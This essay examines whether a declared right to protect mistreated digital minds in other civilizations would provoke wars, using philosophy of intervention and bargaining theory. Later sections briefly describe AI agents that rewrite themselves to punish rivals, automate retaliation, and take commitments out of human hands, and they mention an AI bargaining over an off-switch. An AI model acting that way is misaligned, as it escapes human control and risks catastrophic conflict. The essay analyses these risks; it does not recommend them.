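# Would a standing right to protect minds in other civilizations cause catastrophic wars?

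## What is a standing right of intervention, and why would anyone want one?

Humanitarian intervention is the use of military force across a border to stop grave abuse that a government commits, or fails to prevent, against the people under its rule. India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979 are standard examples. The standard example of non-intervention is Rwanda in 1994, where nearly a million people died in under three months and no outside army came to prevent it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*. In each case, governments made a decision about a single emergency. A standing right of intervention would instead be a general permission, declared in advance, to use force inside another society to stop grave abuse of minds there.

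A standing right of intervention matters most for a future, which may never arrive, where several civilizations with advanced technology share space. A civilization here is a self-governing society with its own territory, resources and values, and its members may be biological, digital or both. Digital minds, which run as software on computers, raise the stakes considerably. Nobody has settled whether software can suffer. If some of it can, those minds are moral patients, meaning that their treatment matters for its own sake, and a civilization could make enormous numbers of them because a copy needs little beyond the hardware and energy to run it. Whoever controls the hardware could also pause them, alter them or cut them off from all contact. A society with cruel values and a lot of computing power might mistreat more minds than have ever lived on Earth, entirely inside its own borders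 and without threatening anyone else.

Some plans for dividing up space would leave such a society alone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) quotes a 2018 suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill to split the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies apiece, and let the owners trade. Althaus and colleagues worry that such broad sovereignty would give the worst owners unchecked power within their domains, and they read MacAskill as having since become more pessimistic about the idea too. A standing right of intervention is one answer to that worry. It would let an outside civilization (the intervener) use or threaten force against the civilization in which the minds live (the host).

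### The five parts of the right

Proposals for such a right can sound alike but differ greatly, because the right has five parts that can vary independently.

The right could be held by any civilization acting alone, a coalition above a certain size, or a common body to which all the civilizations belong. Definitions of humanitarian intervention mostly leave this open. One that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a model refers only to "a state (or group of states)". Between civilizations the choice matters a great deal, because if every civilization holds the right separately, each host faces as many possible attackers as it has neighbours.

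A standing right must also specify which abuses trigger it. Writers on human wars set the bar high. The political theorist Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, requires violations so massive that a people's bare survival or minimal liberty is at stake, while an international commission in 2001 required large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing. All such thresholds are vague about numbers, but Walzer thinks the vagueness is harmless. Nardin's *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* reports that he sees no continuum of abuses, only a chasm "with nastiness on one side and genocide on the other". That may hold for human beings, but the chasm is much harder to see when the victims are software. Two civilizations could disagree in good faith about whether deleting one of a thousand identical copies is a killing, or whether it is cruel to run a mind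 at a hundredth of its normal speed if the mind cannot notice.

The trigger should at least concern how a host treats minds, whatever ideology it professes. One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols committed vast atrocities with little ideology, so a remedy aimed at fanatics would have missed them. A trigger can also become too broad. Althaus and colleagues suggest in a note that a rule against imposing extreme harm should probably protect the moral outlooks of fanatics as well, and give the gratuitous burning of holy books as an example. A right that covered such offences would permit force over many things besides torture.

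Somebody must also judge whether a host has crossed the line. A court or council could do it, or each intervener could judge for itself, which is simpler but more alarming, because interveners tend to be sure of their own goodness. When the essay was discussed on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, a sociologist from Indonesia raised the massacres there in 1965–66. Between 500,000 and a million people died, and Western powers that presented themselves as champions of freedom provided encouragement and intelligence support. A co-author of the essay replied that a fanatical anti-communism drove the killings and that they betrayed liberal principles. Even if they did, an intervener that judges its own case can betray its principles without noticing. The evidence would also be poor, because the host owns the machines on which the alleged victims run.

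The force the right allows ranges from a threat or a blockade, to a strike on one facility, to invasion and the removal of a government. Walzer first thought that rescuers should end the killing, depose the tyrant if they must, and go home, but he later found this too simple. Nardin explains that rescue may require occupation, trusteeship and years of rebuilding when the causes of an atrocity lie deep in a society's attitudes or institutions. A right that requires rescuers to leave once the killing stops may therefore fail to protect anyone for long, but a right that lets them stay begins to look like a licence to govern other people.

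Finally, the right may only permit intervention, or it may also carry a duty to intervene. Rwanda shifted the human debate from whether states may intervene to whether it can be wrong of them not to. Some philosophers argue that if a government fails to protect its people's rights, the obligation passes to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these default duties. Walzer is more cautious. He saw compelling moral reasons to intervene in Tibet, Chechnya and East Timor, but also daunting risks and small chances of success, and he allows a state to weigh these against each other. A duty makes intervention more predictable for a host. The host can gamble that others won't use a permission to intervene, but that gamble is worse if they have a duty and take it seriously.

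A standing right of intervention differs from support for rescue in general because everybody knows about it beforehand and can plan around it. A person can believe that Vietnam was right to drive out the Khmer Rouge, the regime behind Cambodia's killing fields, and still oppose a standing right, because a judgment on a single rescue comes after the facts are in and binds nobody in the next case. A person can also oppose a standing right without supporting an absolute ban on outsiders using force.

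### The case for having one

The best argument for the right is that some victims have no other defender. Walzer, in *The Politics of Rescue* (1995), calls humanitarian intervention "much abused, no doubt, but morally necessary" when suffering is extreme and no local forces seem able to end it. Human victims can sometimes flee, strike, hide or fight, but a digital mind on its owner's hardware may be unable to do any of these things. If the owner can edit the mind, it may even lose the desire to resist or escape. If everyone else in the host civilization approves of the abuse or doesn't know about it, help can only come from outside.

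A known rule might also prevent abuse without any fighting. Suppose the host gains *B* from mistreating its digital minds, would lose *C* if outsiders intervened, and puts the probability of intervention at *p*. The abuse is worthwhile to the host only while *B* is greater than *p* × *C*. For illustration, if *C* is twenty times *B*, the abuse stops being worthwhile once *p* rises above 5%. A host that has watched its neighbours ignore such abuse for centuries will estimate *p* to be close to zero. If the neighbours then declare a standing right and the host believes them, *p* rises and the abuse may stop.

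The British philosopher John Stuart Mill put great faith in this sort of effect. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), he wanted nations to settle in advance which cases justify war. He thought that if one strong country forbade any power to send soldiers against another country's rebels, the declaration "alone" would almost immediately free every people that wanted liberty enough to be able to keep it. This support is weaker than it looks, because Mill was predicting the effect of a policy no country had yet tried, and he was writing about keeping foreign armies out of revolutions, where the act to deter is a visible march across a border. The sum above also assumes that the host weighs gains against losses. A host that exploits digital minds for profit probably does, but one that hurts them because it thinks they deserve it may count the suffering itself as a gain, and there may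 be no penalty that would make it stop.

Althaus and colleagues' essay is about hosts of that second sort. It defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They count only three states today as clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. They say this small share is reassuring now because it limits the damage, but it might not be reassuring later. Fanatics who controlled 1% of the reachable universe would have an enormous quantity of matter and energy, and advanced AI would make it easy to turn some of it into suffering minds, so they could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

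The claim depends on such regimes lasting, and the essay gives reasons to expect that they would. Protest has not brought down the most totalitarian governments in history. Stalin and Mao died in power, foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the governments of North Korea and Iran have survived since 1948 and 1979 despite predictions of their fall. AI could make revolt harder still by strengthening surveillance and propaganda, and life extension or copying a ruler's brain into software could let a dictator rule indefinitely. The sample of regimes is small, and the argument about future technology is speculative. Still, if the argument is even roughly right, it considerably strengthens the case for outside force, because outside force ended two of the worst of these regimes.

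Some people say we should create eternal suffering on purpose. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and asked whether they agreed that if hell did not exist "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They classed respondents as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. The share who met all three conditions was 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two similar statements, about wanting such a system and about being willing to create one, gave roughly comparable figures.

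The researchers themselves say these numbers need careful handling. They analysed only 1,084 of the 3,082 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave no valid adult age or badly contradicted themselves. For example, some gave shares of humanity deserving very happy lives and deserving endless pain that added up to well over 100%. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents passed these checks. Of those who did, 51% wanted hell created, 25% wanted that and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met the full test, which suggests that many had not thought about what they were endorsing. The samples came from online panels and do not represent their countries. Some paid respondents may have read the question simply as a chance to condemn evil. A stricter filter, which left 748 people, gave similar though slightly milder results.

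So the survey is poor evidence of how common the wish is in any given country, and no evidence of what a government would do. But it does make it hard to argue that the wish is extremely rare. The researchers also worry that, with a sufficiently powerful AI, merely stating a preference might be enough to have it carried out.

If such a regime did arise, other powers might well leave it alone, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons. They may be unable to stop it. Technology or sheer distance may make the future defense-dominant, meaning that defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, so a weak regime could hold off a far stronger one. North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, already does something like this because it can threaten terrible damage to anyone who tries to stop its abuses. Other powers may also be unwilling to intervene. Voters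 may favour isolation, and people may fear that intervention is a form of colonialism, care more about the autonomy of distant societies than about suffering inside them, or doubt that digital minds feel anything. A regime may also be useful as an ally, as Stalin's was to the Western powers against Hitler.

A standing right might affect the reasons that concern motivation, but not those that concern ability. A civilization that has bound itself in advance would find it harder to cite sovereignty or its friendship with the tyrant as an excuse for staying out. But if the host's defences are too strong to overcome, declaring a right to intervene doesn't weaken them, and may give the host a reason to strengthen them.

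Althaus and colleagues propose a founding charter for the era after advanced AI, but not a standing right of intervention. They think the charter's most important provision might be a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They leave to future work how anyone would monitor and enforce that law across intergalactic distances. They also warn that insisting on totally disempowering fanatics, whatever the consequences, would itself risk conflict. A supporter of the standing right can reply that a ban nobody may enforce protects only minds in civilizations that already obey it. That reply seems correct, though incomplete, and it is why the idea still appeals even to people who dislike war.

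### Mill, Walzer, Rawls and the United Nations

People debated when to fight for strangers long before anyone talked about digital minds, and most who have thought hard about it start from a presumption against doing so. When a people struggles against its own native rulers, Mill wrote, the answer to whether foreigners may help by force is "as a general rule, No". He argued that liberty lasts only where people value it enough to fight for it, so liberty given to them by foreign soldiers would soon be lost. But he allowed outsiders to impose a compromise in a civil war that neither side can finish, to treat a despot's opponents as allies in self-defence, and to intervene where another foreign power is already holding a people down. In the last category, he thought England and France together could have prevented Russia's army from helping Austria crush the Hungarian revolt of 1849.

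Mill's main reason applies poorly to digital minds. His test is whether the oppressed will "brave labour and danger" to free themselves, and a mind that its owner can switch off has no way to pass it. In the same essay, Mill confined his rules to "civilized" nations and held that "barbarians" had no rights as nations. A future intervener could use the same argument to deny the rights of any host whose way of life it found sufficiently strange.

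Walzer keeps Mill's presumption against intervention but grounds it differently. In *The Moral Standing of States*, his reply to critics, he presumes that the state is the arena in which a community exercises self-determination, so foreign armies must stay out. Massacre defeats this presumption, because a government that slaughters its people can hardly claim to represent them. In such cases Walzer drops the self-help test. As Nardin summarizes his view, victims of massacre need not first prove themselves by fighting. The intervener must show that the case is exceptional and that nothing else will work. Its motives may be mixed, as they were in every case Walzer knew of. He also rejects the objection that a state must rescue all victims or none. Nardin rejects it too, arguing that having failed one group of victims is a poor reason to fail the next.

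John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He calls regimes that refuse to honour reasonable rules among peoples outlaw states. Those rules include respect for a short list of urgent human rights, one of which is the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. Martin, in *Walzer and Rawls on Just Wars and Humanitarian Interventions* (2007), finds the two theories close enough to treat almost as one, since both base the justification of war on human rights. In a footnote, Rawls also considered a case close to the one at issue here, a developed society that is harmless to its neighbours but keeps slaves and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He would begin by trying to persuade it and excluding it from cooperation. If the abuses were egregious and sanctions failed, he thought force acceptable,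 even though the society harmed no one outside its borders.

Governments came closest to adopting a standing rule in 2005. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* traces the effort to the failure to prevent atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans, followed by NATO's war over Kosovo, which many condemned as an illegal use of force. The Canadian government then set up the commission whose threshold for intervention appears above. Its 2001 report argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's own population, and that other states have a residual responsibility when a government cannot or will not meet that duty. At the 2005 World Summit, heads of state and government accepted part of this. They agreed that each state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should help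 it by peaceful means. They also declared themselves prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means prove inadequate and the authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their population.

That last phrase excludes most of what a standing right would grant. The summit named the triggers in advance, as a standing right would, but it gave no state permission to act alone and left each decision to a council that may decide to do nothing. The text is also a political commitment that builds on states' existing legal duties and creates no new legal ground for war. Nearly two hundred governments agreed on which crimes are intolerable, but they would not agree that anyone who saw those crimes could attack.

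There were reasons for their reluctance other than indifference to the victims. Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations, compares John Stuart Mill and Michael Walzer in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009). He concludes that those who want more intervention than Walzer allowed still need to explain convincingly when it is likely to do more good than harm. For a single rescue, that means weighing the people it saves against the people it kills, and asking whether it has a reasonable chance of success. For a standing right, the explanation must also cover how others might respond to the rule. A cruel host may arm itself, or threaten its captives to keep rescuers away. Rival civilizations may rush to commit themselves to positions they cannot back down from. Desperate groups may start revolts in the hope of a rescue that never comes, and a conqueror may use protection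 as a pretext. The objection to the right is that such harms, added up across every civilization subject to it, may exceed the abuse it prevents.

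## Why would advanced civilizations fight over mistreated minds instead of settling?

Most of the harm people fear from a standing right comes from war or preparing for it, and it isn't obvious why advanced civilizations would go to war at all. War kills people and destroys things both sides could have used. If two civilizations can roughly foresee how a war over mistreated minds would end, they should be able to agree on something like that outcome without fighting.

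The political scientist James Fearon made this puzzle central to the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that a good explanation must show why the two sides failed to find a settlement they both preferred, not just that a leader expected to gain by fighting. This idea has spread so widely that Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, say it has replaced the older picture of states simply seeking victory. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Such splits exist because a fight would waste $40.

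### A bargain over somebody else's minds

Suppose civilization B abuses digital minds on its computers and civilization A wants to protect them. Let *x* be the share of B's computation that is freed from abuse. If A fights and wins, it frees everything, so *x* is 1. If it loses, *x* is 0. A would win with probability 0.3, and war would leave each side worse off by 0.1, measured on the same scale as *x*. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

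War is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so A prefers any settlement above 0.2. B keeps whatever it doesn't free, and war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to B, so B accepts any *x* up to 0.4. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between 0.2 and 0.4 to war. In general, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' losses from fighting, so its width equals their combined losses.

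Fearon measures those costs relative to what is at stake, so they count for less to a civilization that cares more about the victims. If A came to care ten times as much about each victim, the same losses in ships and lives would count as only 0.01, and A's minimum would rise from 0.2 to 0.29. B's limit would still be 0.4. Compassion would therefore make A demand more, but it couldn't close the range on its own. If B were equally devoted to its practices, the range would shrink to between 0.29 and 0.31, leaving very little room for mistakes.

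*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) studies conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities about as broad as a person's. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's list of causes of war. The main text covers private information, inability to commit to peace, miscoordination, and preferences under which the parties lose little by fighting. An appendix adds disputes over things that the parties can neither divide nor allocate at random. Clifton argues informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, this covers all the ways rational agents could end up fighting. A doctrine of protecting foreign minds could worsen each of these problems, but it could also ease some of them.

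### What the other side can't see

Suppose that A has a secret weapon and privately believes its chance of winning is 0.6. It now demands at least 0.5. B doesn't know about the weapon, still puts A's chance at 0.3, and will concede no more than 0.4. They can't agree on a figure, although B would accept anything up to 0.7 if it knew what A knows. No settlement is acceptable to both sides whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than their combined losses from war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2.

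A could tell B about the weapon, but B would suspect a bluff, and proving that it existed might help B build a defence. Fearon finds this problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved and where the Russians were weak. If they had said so, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

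Declaring a standing right probably wouldn't make A's intentions clear to B if A sacrificed and risked nothing by declaring it. Fearon shows that a state that wouldn't fight will make such an announcement as readily as one that would, so the other side learns nothing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A can show B more of its resolve by making the declaration harder to make if it is bluffing, for instance by building a rescue fleet or by arranging for its leaders to lose office if they back down. But such signals often work by creating a real danger of war, and Fearon warns that they may increase the overall risk.

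Civilizations that think differently are especially likely to misjudge each other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to people and AIs and gives many reasons they might disagree about who would win. For example, they would have no earlier wars to learn from, and they might draw different conclusions from the same data. Some weapons that kill humans would also not harm software. The same reasons would apply to a biological civilization and a digital one that had never fought each other.

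A also needs to know how B treats its minds, first to judge what a war would be worth and later to check that B is keeping its side of a deal. This could be very hard to learn. Clifton suggests that there may be no short description of how willing a very complex civilization is to fight, and that outsiders might have to run computationally intensive simulations to find out. It may be at least as hard to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering. If the mind tells an inspector that it is content, the inspector still has to work out whether its owner edited it to say so.

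Innocent hosts may also refuse inspection, because the computers that run the alleged victims may run their defences too. If A treats refusal as an admission of guilt, it will attack hosts that were only keeping military secrets. A could avoid some of these wars by agreeing with hosts in advance on what counts as evidence and by designing inspections that examine minds without exposing weapons. Such inspections may be difficult in practice, and whether more capable agents could manage them is an open question.

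Better information doesn't always bring peace, either. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that models based on private information usually assume that fully informed states never fight, an assumption that fits the 1930s badly. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain what sort of opponent it faced and less willing to satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him". Similarly, inspectors in B might find much worse abuse than A had imagined, and A might then reject a settlement it had been ready to sign.

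### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if A and B agree on all the facts, no court or police force can make them keep a deal. Suppose that B is growing and A expects its own chance of winning a war to fall from 0.3 to 0.05 within a century. Attacking now is worth 0.2 to A, but after that century B will concede no more than 0.15, whatever it promises today. B can offer very generous terms for the coming century, but if A cares about the thousands of years that follow, those terms make little difference, and A may attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is strong, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

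Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and derives a condition for it. Roughly, bargaining breaks down when power shifts between rounds by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, A's chance of winning falls by 0.25, more than the saving of 0.2. If the fall came in many small steps, A and B could renegotiate at each one. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in ability, which seem quite likely between civilizations whose technology is still improving.

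A standing right also gives B reason to distrust A. If A settles for 0.3 today, its right doesn't lapse, and the abuse that continues in the other 70% of B's computation gives it a reason to come back. If A is the one growing stronger, B can see that the settlement may last only until A can demand the rest, which gives B a motive to attack early. B must also pay for its defences for as long as the right stands, and Powell notes that states may prefer war when deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A could ease these fears, if B believed it, by saying exactly what a host gets for complying. For instance, A could promise not to attack any host that ends certain listed abuses and lets inspectors confirm it, however much A dislikes the rest of what that host does.

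Some deals are unstable because carrying them out changes the balance of power. In Goldstein's example, an AI that agrees to have an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute. B might argue that admitting inspectors or freeing minds would weaken it too, since inspectors would learn how its computers are laid out and freed minds might go to work for A.

B's government may also be unable to keep its promises. *Weak sovereignty and interstate war* models a government whose own subjects may break its bargain with a foreign state. If the government is strong enough, peace holds. If it is weaker, the foreign state has to bear some of the cost, perhaps by subsidizing enforcement, and may decide that war is cheaper. The historical cases are the American invasion of Mexico in 1916 and the Red Army's departure from East Germany without a fight in 1989. The abuse of digital minds could easily be a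 private activity, so B's rulers might sincerely ban it and fail to stop it. If A held them responsible for every violation, it would end up attacking weak governments that were trying to help. Paying for some of their policing might protect more minds.

### All or nothing

Now suppose that A's doctrine forbids it to accept anything below 1, which is full protection. B will go no higher than 0.4, so no division of the computation can satisfy both. Fearon agrees that all-or-nothing disputes could in principle cause rational states to fight, but he doubts that there are many. States can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another issue or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

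Payment could work for A and B too. If B frees every mind, it needs compensation worth at least 0.6 to do as well as it would in a war. Full protection is worth 1 to A, so A can pay up to 0.8 and do at least as well as it would by fighting. If they value the payment equally, any price between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war.

Governments have ended slavery by paying slaveholders. Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics* gives two examples. Britain compensated slaveholders in 1837, after abolishing slavery in 1833, and in 1862 the United States paid loyal slaveholders $300 for each person freed in the District of Columbia. Both abolitions were bloodless. However, both governments could compel the slaveholders to obey, and A has no such power over B. A doctrine that forbids rewarding abusers would also rule out this sort of deal, even when it would free everyone.

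Powell argues that some deals beat war even if a dispute really is indivisible. War is in effect a lottery with heavy losses for both sides, so A and B could hold a lottery with the same odds instead. B would free everyone with probability 0.3 and otherwise free no one. Compared with war, this raises A's expected result from 0.2 to 0.3 and B's from 0.6 to 0.7. The obstacle is that the loser may decide to fight anyway, so Powell classes indivisibility as a commitment problem. A war would give the mistreated minds the same odds as drawing lots and kill people as well, although drawing lots over whether billions of minds go on suffering sounds monstrous. If A is willing to fight but refuses to draw lots even when B would honour the result, something other than the victims' prospects must be motivating A.

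### Missed deals and cheap wars

A and B can also miss a deal that both know exists, because the range contains many settlements and they want different ones. If A commits to 0.38 and B to 0.22, each without knowing what the other will do, they may fight even though either figure would have been better for both. Fearon assumes that rational states will find an efficient settlement if they can. Clifton doesn't assume this, and treats incompatible commitments as a central way for such failures to become catastrophic.

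People often solve problems like this by choosing whatever stands out. Goldstein recalls an observation by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, that when players must each silently name a positive number and win only if their answers match, they tend to say 1. A protective doctrine could help by giving both sides an obvious place to stop, such as "no torture", which is easier to recognize than "31% of the computation". But the most obvious stopping place is full protection for every mind, which in the example lies far outside the range. A doctrine limited to the worst abuses is more likely to provide a stopping place that B would accept.

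So far we have assumed that both sides see war as bad for them, but some agents might not. Clifton describes spiteful agents, which want the other side to do badly, and unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than settle for less than they wanted. Clifton thinks extreme versions of these traits are unlikely. Milder versions still shrink the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes all the other causes of war more dangerous.

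A host that thinks its victims deserve to suffer may well feel this way about anyone who comes to rescue them. An intervener could become spiteful too. Suppose A believes that abusers deserve to suffer, and counts B's ruin as a benefit worth 0.25. War then gives A a net gain of 0.15 instead of a loss of 0.1, so A will accept nothing below 0.45. B will still concede at most 0.4, so no settlement is acceptable to both. If A's doctrine is only about rescue and treats harm to the host as regrettable, there are still settlements that both would accept.

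### Would a settlement betray the victims?

Anyone who wants the right for the victims' sake may find settlements in the range from 0.2 to 0.4 repugnant, because even the best one for A leaves 60% of B's computation unchanged, and the worst leaves almost 80%. Both civilizations prefer these settlements to war, but the minds left behind weren't consulted.

The strength of this objection depends on what war would do for those minds. At these odds, war frees 30% of the computation on average, but seven times out of ten it frees nobody. A settlement at 0.4 protects more minds on average, without the risk of freeing none. The objection is much stronger for settlements below 0.3. A would accept 0.22 only because peace spares A its own losses, but the victims would do better on average if A fought.

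That comparison leaves out the victims who would die in the fighting. A war over computers would probably destroy many of the minds running on them. If A destroyed a third of them even when it won, war would free only 20% on average, and every settlement in the range would free at least that share. Someone who thinks death is better than endless torture would count those deaths differently, perhaps even as a reason for war.

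The settlement could also give every victim some protection instead of saving some and abandoning the rest. B might give up its worst practices everywhere more readily than it would give up all its practices on a third of its machines. Every mind would then be safe from torture, though some might still do forced labour. That would still be unjust, and A would have agreed not to attack over it. But A can make that promise without calling the remaining abuse acceptable, and it can go on arguing, refusing to trade and offering to buy the victims' freedom. The objection gives A a good reason to bargain for the most protective settlement B would accept, instead of keeping the resources that peace saves for itself, but not to fight a war that would leave the victims worse off.

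### When protection becomes a sacred value

Some people would refuse every settlement on principle because they hold sacred values, which they will not trade for anything else. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats such refusals as one of the main ways fanaticism leads to war. If people regard something as infinitely valuable, no concession can make up for losing even a little of it, and an offer of compromise can easily backfire. Althaus and colleagues cite the rival claims over the site in Jerusalem holy to both Jews and Muslims, and imperial Japan, which still refused to surrender after losing its navy and seeing an atomic bomb destroy Hiroshima.

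They also suggest that fanatics' threats are more credible than their promises. If a fanatic thinks that his neighbours deserve to die, they will believe his threats to kill them more readily than his offers of help. Finland and the Soviet Union went to war in 1939 partly because the Finns couldn't trust Moscow to stop at its first territorial demands. Less than two years later, Nazi Germany broke its own pact with Moscow and invaded the Soviet Union. These examples are weak evidence, because governments that aren't fanatical break treaties too.

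If B is fanatical, A will probably believe its threats to kill its captives and doubt its promises to treat them better. B could likewise believe A's threats and doubt its promises. If A has taught its citizens for generations that B's rulers are monsters, B will easily believe that A might invade. B will find it harder to believe that A would leave it alone after a partial settlement, because A's citizens may see nothing wrong with breaking a promise to monsters. B can therefore expect to gain less from any concession as A's condemnation grows fiercer.

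Strong moral convictions needn't have this effect. Althaus and colleagues contrast fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. Even an absolute rule needn't be dangerous. A civilization that refuses ever to torture anyone can keep that rule whatever its neighbours do. A rule that it must fight until nobody anywhere tortures is dangerous because whether it is at war then depends on how its worst neighbour behaves.

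If B offered to free 0.4, with inspectors to verify it, and war would free 0.3 on average, A's response would help show whether its doctrine has become sacred in the dangerous sense. If A cares mainly about the minds in B, it should accept, perhaps with disgust and after trying for more. It might have a decent reason to refuse. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight so that others won't think them easy to push around, and A may believe that settling with B would encourage other hosts. But that is a prediction, and A should be able to say what evidence would change its mind. A's doctrine no longer protects the victims if A refuses because it considers any agreement with abusers a betrayal, whatever happens to those victims.

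B may be unable to tell whether A can compromise. If A would settle for 0.2, it has a reason to pretend that it can never compromise, because that may win it a better deal. And if A's leaders spend long enough telling their citizens that compromise is treason, they may become unable to compromise even when they want to.

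## Can declaring the right in advance start a race to commit?

An inability to compromise can also help in bargaining, so A may create one on purpose. A declared right deters B only if B believes that A would act on it, which gives A a motive to make backing down impossible. A could write the right into a constitution that no later government can amend. It could also put a rescue fleet under the control of machines that will attack any host that tortures minds, whatever A's leaders want at the time. Schelling describes the idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". According to Fontaine, when Schelling took up bargaining in the mid-1950s, the main question in American policy debates was how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world". A has much the same problem, since it must convince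 B that it would fight for somebody else.

A would have to commit itself in a way that B can verify. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) models a party that offers a contract and may later be tempted to break it. The other side can't see how strong that temptation is. Reliable parties would like to prove themselves through the terms they offer, but unreliable ones would copy those terms. In every equilibrium that passes a standard test of reasonable beliefs, even the most reliable party earns only what the least reliable would earn if everyone knew how unreliable it was. The model leaves out a lot that matters in war, but if the result carries over, A gains nothing from resolve that B can't verify. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand those commitments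 over to AI agents.

B can do the same by building a system that automatically retaliates against anyone who attacks its computers, and showing A the design. Each side would then want to bind itself while the other is still deciding.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies risks from advanced AI, named this problem. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), he considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether somebody's past malice created the choice they face. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation.

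If two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first gets its way. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws out the steering wheel and the other sees it, the first driver wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash.

Being first in this sense depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on when it chooses. If B learns of A's commitment before making its own, B gives way, even if B is a far older civilization. An agent that studies its rival closely may discover a commitment that it will then give in to, so it has a reason to bind itself before it has learned or thought very much. Its rival has the same reason, so both may commit to demands that can't both be met, each unaware of the other's commitment.

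In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, discover the difference, and end up in all-out war.

Those are two well-known formulas for a fair split, and they can disagree. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is $100 for the first party and $50 for the second. Each gets two-thirds of that maximum, or about $67 and $33. If the first party uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to justify asking for $67, a second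 party that uses the Nash solution will think the demand is unfair.

Two civilizations could commit themselves to incompatible definitions of "abuse" and "aggression". Suppose A commits to answering abuse with force, and B commits to answering aggression with everything it has. A counts deleting any copy of a mind as abuse. B routinely deletes spare copies every night, and counts any foreign interference with its computers as aggression. When A learns of the deletions, it imposes the mildest penalty its law allows, a blockade on computer parts. B's defences treat the blockade as aggression and retaliate. Each side has kept a promise it considered purely defensive, and each might have chosen a different definition if it had known the other's.

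### When committing looks worthwhile

A game of Chicken with illustrative numbers shows how tempting the gamble can be. A commits by binding itself to protect the mistreated minds, and B commits by binding itself to keep A out. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A commits** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

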